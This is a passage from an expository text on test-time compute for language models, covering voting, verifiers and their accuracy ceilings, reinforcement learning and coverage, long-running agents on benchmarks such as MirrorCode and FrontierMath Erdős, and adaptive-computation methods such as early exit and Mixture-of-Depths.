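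Some of this coverage is probably luck. On the mathematics word problems, an attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched, and when the answer is a small whole number, a model that makes 10,000 attempts will often hit it by chance. The team read 105 of the chains of thought behind Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers on the school problems and judged over 90% of them valid. This suggests that few of Llama's correct answers there were luck, but it doesn't settle how a model with 160 million parameters reached 57% on harder problems.

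The automatic tests had faults too. On 11.3% of the software issues, they could give different results for the same solution. In competitive programming, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. The models in the study are now far behind the leading ones.

### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Coverage measures how often a system would answer correctly if someone could always pick out the right attempt. A proof checker can do this automatically, but for most questions the user has to choose without knowing the answer.

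Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried selecting a final answer without access to the solution, using a majority vote, a model that scored each attempt, or a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so they captured little of the gain in coverage.

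### Majority voting

In majority voting, the software returns whichever answer comes up most often. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, the vote is right 65% of the time with 3 attempts, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, those figures are 35%, 25% and 2%.

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the attempts, as long as no other answer gets more. A right answer that appears in 30% of attempts wins if the other 70% are scattered over many different mistakes, but loses if 40% of attempts make the same mistake. In that case, more attempts make the loss more certain. As the number of attempts grows, the benchmark score approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is right. A right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts raises coverage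 but has no effect on the vote.

Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct programs or two good essays are rarely identical.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N uses a verifier to select from N attempts. Some verifiers pass or fail each attempt, and the system returns one that passes. Others score each attempt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A scoring verifier is often a reward model, meaning a language model trained to predict whether an answer is right or whether people would prefer it.

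Unlike a vote, best-of-N can select a right answer that appears only once, if the verifier scores it above every wrong one. Scoring it highest becomes harder as N grows, because more attempts produce more wrong answers that the verifier overrates. The reward model in the experiment above scored highly on a public leaderboard for judging reasoning, but its selections stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

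Verifiers can judge either the finished answer or each step of the reasoning. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) compared the two using attempts from PaLM 2, an older Google model. When there were many attempts to choose from, the verifier trained on steps selected much better answers than the one trained on finished answers. Using the last step's score to rate a whole attempt worked better than using the lowest step score or the product of all the step scores.

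### Tree search with step-by-step scores

A verifier that scores steps can also guide the model while it reasons. In beam search, the model writes several candidates for the first step, the verifier scores them, and the software keeps the best few. The model then writes several continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. This directs compute to promising beginnings instead of attempts that went wrong early. In lookahead search, the model also continues each candidate for several steps before the verifier scores it, which takes more compute per decision.

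Snell found that beam search did better than best-of-N at small compute budgets when both generated the same number of solutions. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it eventually did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than either with the same compute budget.

Beam search consistently beat best-of-N on questions of medium difficulty, at budgets from 4 to 256 solutions, but on easy questions larger budgets made beam search worse. Snell attributes this to over-optimisation, in which the search finds steps that score well without being good. Best-of-N uses the verifier once per attempt, while beam search uses it at every step, so the verifier's errors have more chances to affect the result. These differences are one reason to vary the method and the budget with the question.

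Unlike the rules of Go, a trained verifier for reasoning steps can be wrong, and its mistakes limit every method that relies on it.

### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose 10% of attempts at a question are right, and the verifier accepts every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts all 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a 69% chance (100/145) of being right.

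More attempts do not raise this figure. They only raise the chance that at least one attempt passes, which is already 96% after 20 attempts. A single attempt by a stronger model that is right 70% of the time would do better than an unlimited number of these attempts.

If f is the share of wrong attempts that pass, the general formula is

chance that an accepted answer is right = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

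Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones. Accepted answers are then right 95% of the time on a question the model gets right in half its attempts, but only 17% of the time on one it gets right in 1% of attempts. To reach 90% on the harder question, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 900 wrong attempts. The verifier therefore has to be most accurate on hard questions, where repeated attempts are most tempting.

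Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting half the right ones only doubles the number of attempts needed. But in the first example, rejecting half the right answers would also lower the share of accepted answers that are right from 69% to 53%, because wrong answers would still pass at the same rate.

Across a mixed set of questions, accepted answers become less reliable as the number of attempts grows. Take 50 easy questions with p = 50% and 50 hard ones with p = 1%, use the same verifier, and stop at the first attempt that passes:

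| Attempts allowed per question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 48.7 | 13.3 | 35.4 |
| 20 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 21.8 |
| No limit | 56.0 | 44.0 | 12.0 |

The early attempts solve the easy questions. After that, nearly every answer that passes the check is a wrong answer to a hard question. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, five attempts are much better than twenty, even if computation is free.

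Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They had models write short Python functions for two standard benchmarks, usually with at least 200 attempts per task on one and 50 on the other. The benchmarks' original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger hidden set of tests showed which of the accepted programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

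Weaker models produced a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The team then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

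The best number of attempts varied between model families, and for some it was much higher when errors carried a small penalty. The experiments used 2024 models and simple programming tasks, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any model whose verifier sometimes passes wrong answers.

Improving the verifier can therefore help more than making more attempts. In the first example, adding a second check that also passes 5% of wrong attempts, but makes its mistakes independently of the first, would raise the chance that an accepted answer is correct from 69% to 98%. If both checks were sets of tests written from the same misunderstanding, the second would add much less.

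### Comparing the methods on newer models

In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared ways of choosing among attempts without an outside verifier. They tried ordinary voting, voting among only the shortest or only the longest attempts, and a version of beam search. They generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 billion to 235 billion parameters. The questions came from three sets of AIME competition problems and from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

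The relationship between an attempt's length and its accuracy varied by model. For DeepSeek-R1, shorter attempts were more often right than longer ones on both easy problems (95% versus 72%) and hard ones (61% versus 48%). Qwen3-32B also did better with short attempts on easy problems, but on hard problems its long attempts were right 45% of the time and its short ones 22%. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the team compared only problems that had both short and long attempts.

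Agarwal and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. But in their main results, with eight attempts per question, voting across all the attempts was the best method or close to it. Where another method beat it, the margin was a single problem on an AIME set or at most 1.5 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. They recommend voting across many attempts when compute is plentiful. When compute is scarce, they recommend one ordinary attempt for models like Qwen3-32B, and for models like R1 they suggest starting several attempts and keeping the first to finish.

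That last option may save less computation than the study suggests. The study lists 10,400 tokens per question for the first-to-finish method and 106,000 for voting with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The first attempt to finish took about 9,600 tokens on average. Eight attempts running side by side up to that point would have produced about 77,000 tokens, so the 10,400 figure seems to leave out most of the tokens from the seven attempts that were stopped. The method does shorten the wait, from 18,300 tokens in sequence to 9,600.

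Beam search did not help the reasoning models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, and wider beams often made results worse. Their search kept the continuations to which the model assigned the highest probability, with no verifier to score the steps, so this finding doesn't contradict Snell's results. They did not test best-of-N with a verifier either, so the study cannot show whether a good verifier would beat voting on these models.

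### Does reinforcement learning add ability or only reliability?

Researchers also cite coverage at large k as evidence in a dispute about training. The reinforcement learning described in the previous section greatly improves a model's first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems that its base model (the version before this training) could not solve in any reasonable number of attempts.

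Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model had about nine points more coverage than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage at 256 attempts fell.

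An example with two questions shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves one question on 20% of attempts and the other on 1%, and training changes these rates to 80% and zero. Average accuracy on the first attempt rises from 10.5% to 40%. But the base model has higher coverage from the eleventh attempt on, and after 300 attempts it reaches 97% while the trained model remains at 50%.

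Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable school problems, where accuracy was below 5%. The base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing rarely passes the tests. The trained models' answers were also less varied, but raising their temperature to restore variety did not close the gap.

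The base model also assigned high probability to the reasoning that the trained model wrote, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training made existing solutions more frequent without creating new ones. By contrast, training a model on reasoning written by a stronger one raised coverage at every k they tested.

Later work has mostly accepted that the curves can cross and argued about the cause. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves, on which training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a right one. This is plausible because training uses so few attempts. Yue and colleagues sampled 8 responses per problem in their training runs. If each response has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that any of the 8 is right is under 8%. Sampling 32 raises it to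 28%. When the team tried 32, coverage improved slightly, but the base model still finished ahead.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion more directly. It followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts for the first time, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable within that limit. The total can therefore fall even though the model can solve some new problems. Updating the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed raised coverage above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while updating it on problems it already solved more often could lower coverage.

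Other results support this. In the e3 experiments, which raised problem difficulty in stages, training increased coverage at 32 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that ordering the training problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites work in which the trained model stayed ahead of its base after prolonged training, and offers a theorem to reconcile that work with the findings of Yue and colleagues. Under the theorem's assumptions, the two models' coverage curves must cross if training reduces success on a range of hard problems that the base model can occasionally solve, but need not cross otherwise.

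Other evidence supports the narrower view of what training changes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations and concluded that training changed which outputs the models produced, but not how they represented errors in arithmetic. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a middle position in which training mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of what that model can do.

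Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so its coverage would approach 100% with enough attempts. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in two, a test with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly have missed that solution in the base model. A user would reasonably call this a new ability, but someone who counts anything the base model could ever produce as an existing ability would not.

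The experiments by Yue and colleagues show that a form of reinforcement learning common in 2025 often reduced coverage in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Given the later results, reinforcement learning probably does not have to reduce it. Neither set of results shows what much longer training does to the largest commercial models, whose base versions outsiders usually cannot test.

The crossing matters to someone choosing between a base model and its trained version only if they can make tens or hundreds of attempts per question and have a verifier that almost never passes a wrong answer. Without such a verifier, they can't pick out the rare right answers that give the base model its lead.

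## Running agents for millions of tokens

An agent can test its work and revise it along the way, whereas a verifier that chooses among finished attempts can't improve any of them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by this use of feedback, in which they act, observe the effect and adapt what they do next.

### The loop of acting and checking

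A good example is *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It has the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original on any input to see the output. It might run the original on a small file, write code to reproduce the output, run the tests, see which fail and revise the code.

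Epoch AI gives the agent a shell for running commands, a text editor and a tool that runs the visible tests without ending the session. The final scoring adds hidden tests, which make up 34% of the total on average, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

Frequent checks matter because errors accumulate. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the agent gets each one wrong 2% of the time, so it has a 13% chance of finishing without an error. If the only test comes at the end, the agent needs seven or eight complete attempts on average, or about 750 steps. If a test after every step catches each error and the agent redoes only that step, it needs about 102 steps. Real tests miss some errors, but even step-by-step tests that catch nine in ten would raise the chance of a faultless result from 13% to about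 82%.

A model that reasons without tools can check its work only against information it already has. If its reasoning includes the false claim that a library function sorts a list in ascending order, rereading that reasoning will probably confirm the mistake, but running the function once will expose it.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that larger budgets helped most in code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where agents can test their work. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that being able to test work explains the larger gains. That explanation is consistent with the e3 experiment on multiplication, where extra reasoning began to help after the model learned to check its work.

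### Outlasting the context

A long run produces far more text than fits in a model's context. The usual remedy is compaction. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns, and the run continues from there.

Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens, and the scaffold compacts the context into a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens. Each cycle lasts 120 turns and uses about 8.5 million input tokens, counting re-read text. A run that uses 1 billion input tokens contains about 118 cycles but only 14 million tokens of new text. Without compaction, the same run would need a context of 14 million tokens and process about 100 billion input tokens.

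Every summary can lose details. If a detail has a 99% chance of surviving each summary, it has only about a 30% chance of surviving 118 of them. An agent that loses the record of a failed approach may try it again, and one that loses an instruction, such as a ban on changing a file format, may break it. Summaries can also state a guess as a fact. "The fault is probably in the parser" becomes "the fault is in the parser", and the evidence that would have raised doubts is no longer in the context.

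Agents therefore also keep notes and files outside the context, where the exact wording survives. The agent still has to open the right file at the right time, and notes go out of date. A note that all tests pass becomes false when a later change breaks one. In software work, the program and its tests are a better record because the agent can rerun them.

A model with access to a record of its past work may not learn from it. For its benchmark EBR-bench, Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence, as of July 2026, that the models learned from experience. The benchmark covers only one game, but an agent on a long project also needs to learn from experience.

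### Dividing work among subagents

An agent can also hand parts of a job to subagents, which are instances of a model, each with its own context. The main agent writes a brief, and the subagent does the work and returns a short report. For example, a subagent might search 200,000 tokens of log files and return a 500-token report, which leaves the main agent's context free for other work. Several subagents can work at once, which saves time but not necessarily tokens.

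A subagent that receives only a brief has no other information about the job. If the main agent leaves out a constraint it found fifty turns earlier, the subagent may produce competent work that violates it. Two subagents writing parts of one program may choose different date formats, so each part passes its own tests but the combined program fails. The main agent also receives a subagent's report without the evidence behind it, so it may build on a false claim that a bug is fixed. Tests of the combined program can catch many of these faults.

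The time savings also have a limit. If a fifth of a job has to happen in sequence, 100 agents can finish it at most 4.8 times as fast as one agent, and a million agents would still be less than 5 times as fast.

There is little public evidence that subagents help with harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used a scaffold with subagents, persistent memory and a to-do list. An earlier benchmark of open conjectures about integer sequences had found no difference in accuracy between this scaffold and a basic agent, but Adamczewski and Bloom chose it because future models may make better use of it.

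In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly that parallel agents mainly add speed and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly, though he acknowledges that experimental data are scarce. The essay's introduction mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem (a famous question about the equations of fluid flow), which many people attribute to a large swarm of agents. It is hard to know how much the swarm contributed without a comparable run by a single agent.

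### Rebuilding whole programs

Claude Opus 4.7's best-known result on MirrorCode is its version of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the strict rule.

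Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its release in June 2026 with 56%, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* notes that every model failed the most complex tasks. The developers estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*).

The original experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the largest programs, and set no time limit. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. An agent would have to process about 16,500 tokens a second to use all 10 billion in that time, far faster than a model can write a single sequence, so the limit almost certainly counts re-read input. The leaderboard also leaves out the smallest programs, so its scores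 aren't comparable with the original ones.

These programs are open source, so models have probably seen their source code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering, and failed to rebuild some they seemed to remember. Memorisation therefore doesn't appear to explain most of the results, though it may have raised some scores.

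### Open problems in mathematics

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, has much harder problems and checks answers more strictly. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check. The checker accepts only a proof of exactly the stated conjecture or its negation, so wrong answers should almost never pass, however many attempts an agent makes.

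Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra was able to spend more than $300 per attempt because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the scaffold used those of an older model. At the real prices, its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405.

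They also ran further attempts with Astra, varying the budget and the scaffold. Across all attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Adamczewski and Bloom put the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches the intended limit of $300 per problem. Based on the actual cost of the failed attempts, the run cost between $36,000 and $38,000. It had already produced the $405 solution to problem 1, so the remaining $180,000 or more added only the solutions to problems 548 and 571. Some of that money went to re-solving problems, and the extra attempts followed no fixed plan, so these figures give only a rough idea of how quickly returns fall.

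Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems, and none succeeded. If those attempts are typical, its average success rate on those problems is probably below 2%. One likely reason is that Lean can reject a faulty step but doesn't indicate whether a whole approach is promising. In MirrorCode, by contrast, an agent can measure its progress by the number of tests it passes, such as a rise from 1,400 to 1,500.

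Writing a proof in Lean also adds work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof used. Some failed attempts may have contained a good idea that the agent could not formalise within its budget.

The number of solved problems grew quickly, and by 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. Epoch gives no costs for those solutions, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from heavier spending.

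### Human time and tokens

Someone planning a long run needs a rough idea of how many tokens it will take. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to solve the task. This minimum tended to be higher for longer tasks, though it varied a lot.

AISI describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but does not state which quantity the exponent applies to. The natural reading is

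tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

On this reading, a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI's own illustration rises much faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. The increase from a minute to an hour is a factor of about 1,000. If the exponent applies to tokens instead, so that human time grows as tokens to the power b, the hour-long task needs 60 to 350 times as many tokens as the one-minute task. That is closer to 1,000 but still below it, though words like "thousands" are loose.

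In other results, token use is closer to proportional to task length than it is in the illustration. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. At that rate, 17 working weeks of 40 hours would take about 1 billion tokens, whereas the illustration puts a single week in the billions. Some of the discrepancy could come from how people count tokens, because without compaction, a total that includes re-read input grows faster than the amount of work.

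The sample may also understate how steeply token use rises with human time, because it includes a task only if some agent solved it within its token budget. This excludes long tasks that needed more tokens than the limit. AISI plans to publish the underlying work separately. Until then, a tester could assume that doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2.7, which covers both readings of the exponent, and check this against a few successful runs.

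A token bill can grow without AI becoming more expensive for the work it does. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the cost of taking on longer tasks from a rise in AI cost relative to human cost on the same task. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the 2 to 17 weeks of work on gotree would cost $8,000 to $68,000. The $251 run cost 0.4% to 3% of that, though it was expensive by the standards of coding benchmarks.

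These relations come from tasks that a program can score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks favour clear-cut work, and that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on their staff's real tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own work tasks. None met Epoch's standard for employees. A planner who applies AISI's relation to messier work may therefore buy enough tokens for the job and still not get a usable result.

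### Compute extrapolation

Agents may now run for more tokens than the model ever used in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, asks whether performance keeps improving beyond that point. Suppose reinforcement learning used at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task. One model may stop improving at 100,000 tokens, while another is still improving at a million. Tillman calls the second pattern compute extrapolation. The idea applies to any learned way of using compute, including adding agents to a swarm.

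Tillman uses a reference point, N, because a single very long training task would distort a comparison with the maximum. Tasks that each used no more than N account for 99% of all training compute. The exact percentage matters little to him, as long as almost all the learning took place below N.

Suppose we measure compute in tokens, and a developer trains a model on 99,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and 10 attempts of 10 million tokens each. The short attempts use 9.9 billion tokens and the long ones use 0.1 billion, or 1% of the total. N is therefore 100,000 tokens, although the longest attempts were a hundred times as long. If there were 1,000 long attempts instead, they would make up only about 1% of the attempts but use half the compute, and N would be 10 million tokens.

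Tillman describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. For the slope, a tester fits a curve f to the model's performance below N, extends it to a larger amount of compute C, and finds the number p for which

observed performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

If p is 1, the earlier trend continues unchanged, and if p is 0, extra compute adds nothing. To continue the invented example, suppose the score rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens below N:

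| Tokens per task | Score on the earlier trend | Observed score | Slope p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (N) | 40% | 40% | – |
| 1 million | 50% | 46% | 0.6 |
| 10 million | 60% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 100 million | 70% | 50% | 0.33 |

The score stops rising at 10 million tokens, so the ceiling is about 100 times N. The slope depends heavily on the curve the tester chooses for f. If a curve that flattens out fits the data below N equally well and predicts 46% at a million tokens, p at that point is 1 instead of 0.6.

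Tillman thinks the ceiling may often be extremely high, perhaps a thousand to a million times N, or may not exist. He expects higher ceilings on tasks where partial progress is easy to recognise, and further gains from better context management and use of many agents. Compaction could help because each summary returns the model to a familiar context length, even when the whole run is far longer than anything in training.

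He thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not extrapolate in this way, and that developers began to master it only in the year before his essay, perhaps only in some domains. His description of the early models matches the finding in *Budget Internalization* that training with a fixed token limit reduces the gain from further tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens.

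The e3 experiments are the clearest evidence that extrapolation is possible, because the researchers set the training limits themselves. But the experiments took place somewhat earlier than the period Tillman has in mind, used small models, and went no further than 16 times the training limit, far below a thousand times.

For the leading models, the evidence is indirect. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. METR (2026) sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached on any budget. Both compute extrapolation and training on longer tasks, which raises N, would produce this pattern. Outsiders can't tell which is responsible because developers don't publish how much compute they use per task in training. If N in the invented example were 10 million tokens, the same scores would show no extrapolation.

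## Fitting the amount of computation to the question

If every question gets the same compute budget, a budget large enough for the hardest question wastes compute on the others, and one set for the average question leaves the hard ones unfinished. Adaptive compute avoids this by varying the amount from question to question. The network may skip or repeat layers, or the trained model may vary how long it reasons. The amount can also be set outside the model, by a router that sorts incoming questions, a program that allocates attempts to each question, or a user who picks an effort setting.

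### Twelve attempts for two questions

Suppose a program has 12 attempts to split across two questions, and a reliable verifier checks each attempt. An attempt succeeds 50% of the time on one question and 10% of the time on the other. With six attempts at each question, the program solves 0.98 + 0.47 = 1.45 questions on average. With four attempts at the easier question and eight at the harder one, it solves 0.94 + 0.57 = 1.51, and no other fixed split does better.

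To find the best split, compare what the next attempt would add on each question. If a question has success chance p and already has k attempts, then

gain from one more attempt = p × (1 − p)ᵏ

because the extra attempt matters only if the other k fail.

| Attempt | Gain on the 50% question | Gain on the 10% question |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 4th | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| 5th | 0.031 | 0.066 |
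| 8th | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 9th | 0.002 | 0.043 |

Each attempt should go to the question where it adds most. The 4/8 split follows this rule, because moving an attempt to the easier question would lose 0.048 and gain only 0.031, and moving one to the harder question would lose 0.063 and gain only 0.043. The rule works when each extra attempt adds less than the one before. Work on a long proof may yield nothing until the model has written 50,000 tokens, so the planner has to compare larger blocks of compute in such cases.

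Harder questions should not always get more computation. If the second question had no chance of success, all eight of its attempts would be wasted. After nine attempts at each question, a tenth raises the chance of at least one success by 0.039 where p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 10%, but by only 0.009 where p is 1% and 0.001 where p is 50%.

The program does much better if it gets the result of each attempt before making the next. If it works on the 50% question until it succeeds and then uses its remaining attempts on the other, it solves 1.65 questions on average. Knowing which question is easier adds little, because alternating between them and dropping each one once solved gives 1.64. Estimates of difficulty matter more when answers are hard to check, when attempts have to run at the same time, or when the program can't solve some of the questions.

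### A network that learns when to halt

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a recurrent network that sets how much computation it uses on each item in a sequence. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state forward. Graves let the network update this state several times per item and added a halting unit, an extra output that gives a number between 0 and 1 after each update. The network moves on to the next item once these numbers add up to at least 0.99.

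Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The running total is 0.2, then 0.7, then 1.3, so the network stops after three steps. The last step gets the remaining weight, 0.3, and the output is the average of the three steps' outputs, weighted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Because this average changes smoothly with the halting values, ordinary training can adjust them.

Without a penalty, the network would tend to continue for as long as possible. Graves therefore added a charge for computation:

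training loss = prediction loss + τ × (number of steps + leftover weight)

In the example, the penalty is 3.3τ. The number of steps changes only in whole units, so it provides no gradient for training. The leftover weight does provide one, because it shrinks as the earlier halting values rise. Once the first two values add up to 0.99, the model no longer takes the third step.

In one test, networks had to decide whether a list contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks without the mechanism were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or lower, the average error was below 5%, and the more successful networks took more steps for longer lists. On sorting, the error fell from about 12% to about 6%, but the best networks used about nine times as much computation.

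The network became only slightly better at predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. It took extra steps at spaces and punctuation, but not within random ID numbers, which were the hardest parts to predict. This fits the marginal rule, since no amount of computation helps predict a random digit. A system that computes more wherever it is uncertain would waste computation on those digits.

Graves lists the time penalty τ as a weakness, because the networks' behaviour was sensitive to it and he had to set it by hand. The exact form of the penalty also mattered. When Graves penalised the expected number of steps instead, networks set the first halting value just below the threshold and the next ones to zero, which kept the penalty low while they ran many more steps. They also made their final outputs so large that these dominated the average despite a tiny weight.

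### Skipping layers

In early exit, a network produces a token from a middle layer if that layer's prediction already seems reliable. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, tested this with an 8-layer version of Google's T5 model on summarisation, translation and question answering. After each layer, the software calculated a confidence score, such as the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and skipped the remaining layers for that token if the score passed a threshold.

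The team first measured how much computation an ideal stopping rule could save. If the network always stopped at the first layer whose top choice matched the final layer's, generating news summaries took an average of 1.5 layers per token, with almost no loss of quality. In practice, the final layer's choice isn't known in advance, so the rule uses a threshold to decide when to stop. To set it, the user specifies an acceptable average loss of quality, and the software tries increasingly lenient thresholds on sample prompts until one fails a statistical test. The average loss then has a 95% probability of staying within the user's limit, as long as later prompts resemble the sample.

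With a tolerance of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the summariser used 3.75 layers per token and ran about twice as fast. But the confidence score required a calculation over the whole vocabulary after every layer, which roughly doubled the decoder's operations. The method used more compute but still saved time, because the network could do this calculation in parallel with the next layer.

Early exit also leaves gaps in the cache. For example, attention at layer 6 needs the states that earlier tokens had after layer 5, but a token that exited at layer 2 has none. Schuster and colleagues copied the state from the exit layer to the higher layers, which worked well if each higher layer used its own weights to compute keys and values from the copy. Copying the exit layer's keys and values instead cut the summary score from about 38 to 23.

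*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) fixed the total amount of computation and let the network decide which tokens receive it. At certain blocks of layers, a small router scores every token. The highest-scoring tokens go through the block, and the rest skip it unchanged. The best version routed tokens at every other block and let 256 of 2,048 through, which reduced the blocks' computation with the main weights to about 56% of the usual amount.

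For the same training compute, these networks did up to 1.5% better on the training objective than standard ones. Other versions matched the standard network's loss with up to about half the operations per forward pass. Choosing tokens at random gave much worse results, so the routing had learned something useful. The largest models tested had 3 billion parameters.

During generation, a token's place in the top 256 cannot be computed directly because it depends on later tokens that do not exist yet. Raposo and colleagues trained a small predictor to predict whether a token would rank in the top 256, and it was right at least 97% of the time. In training, sequences of equal length receive the same total compute regardless of difficulty. Mixture-of-Depths therefore mainly redistributes compute within a text and does not by itself give a hard question more total compute.

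### Repeating layers

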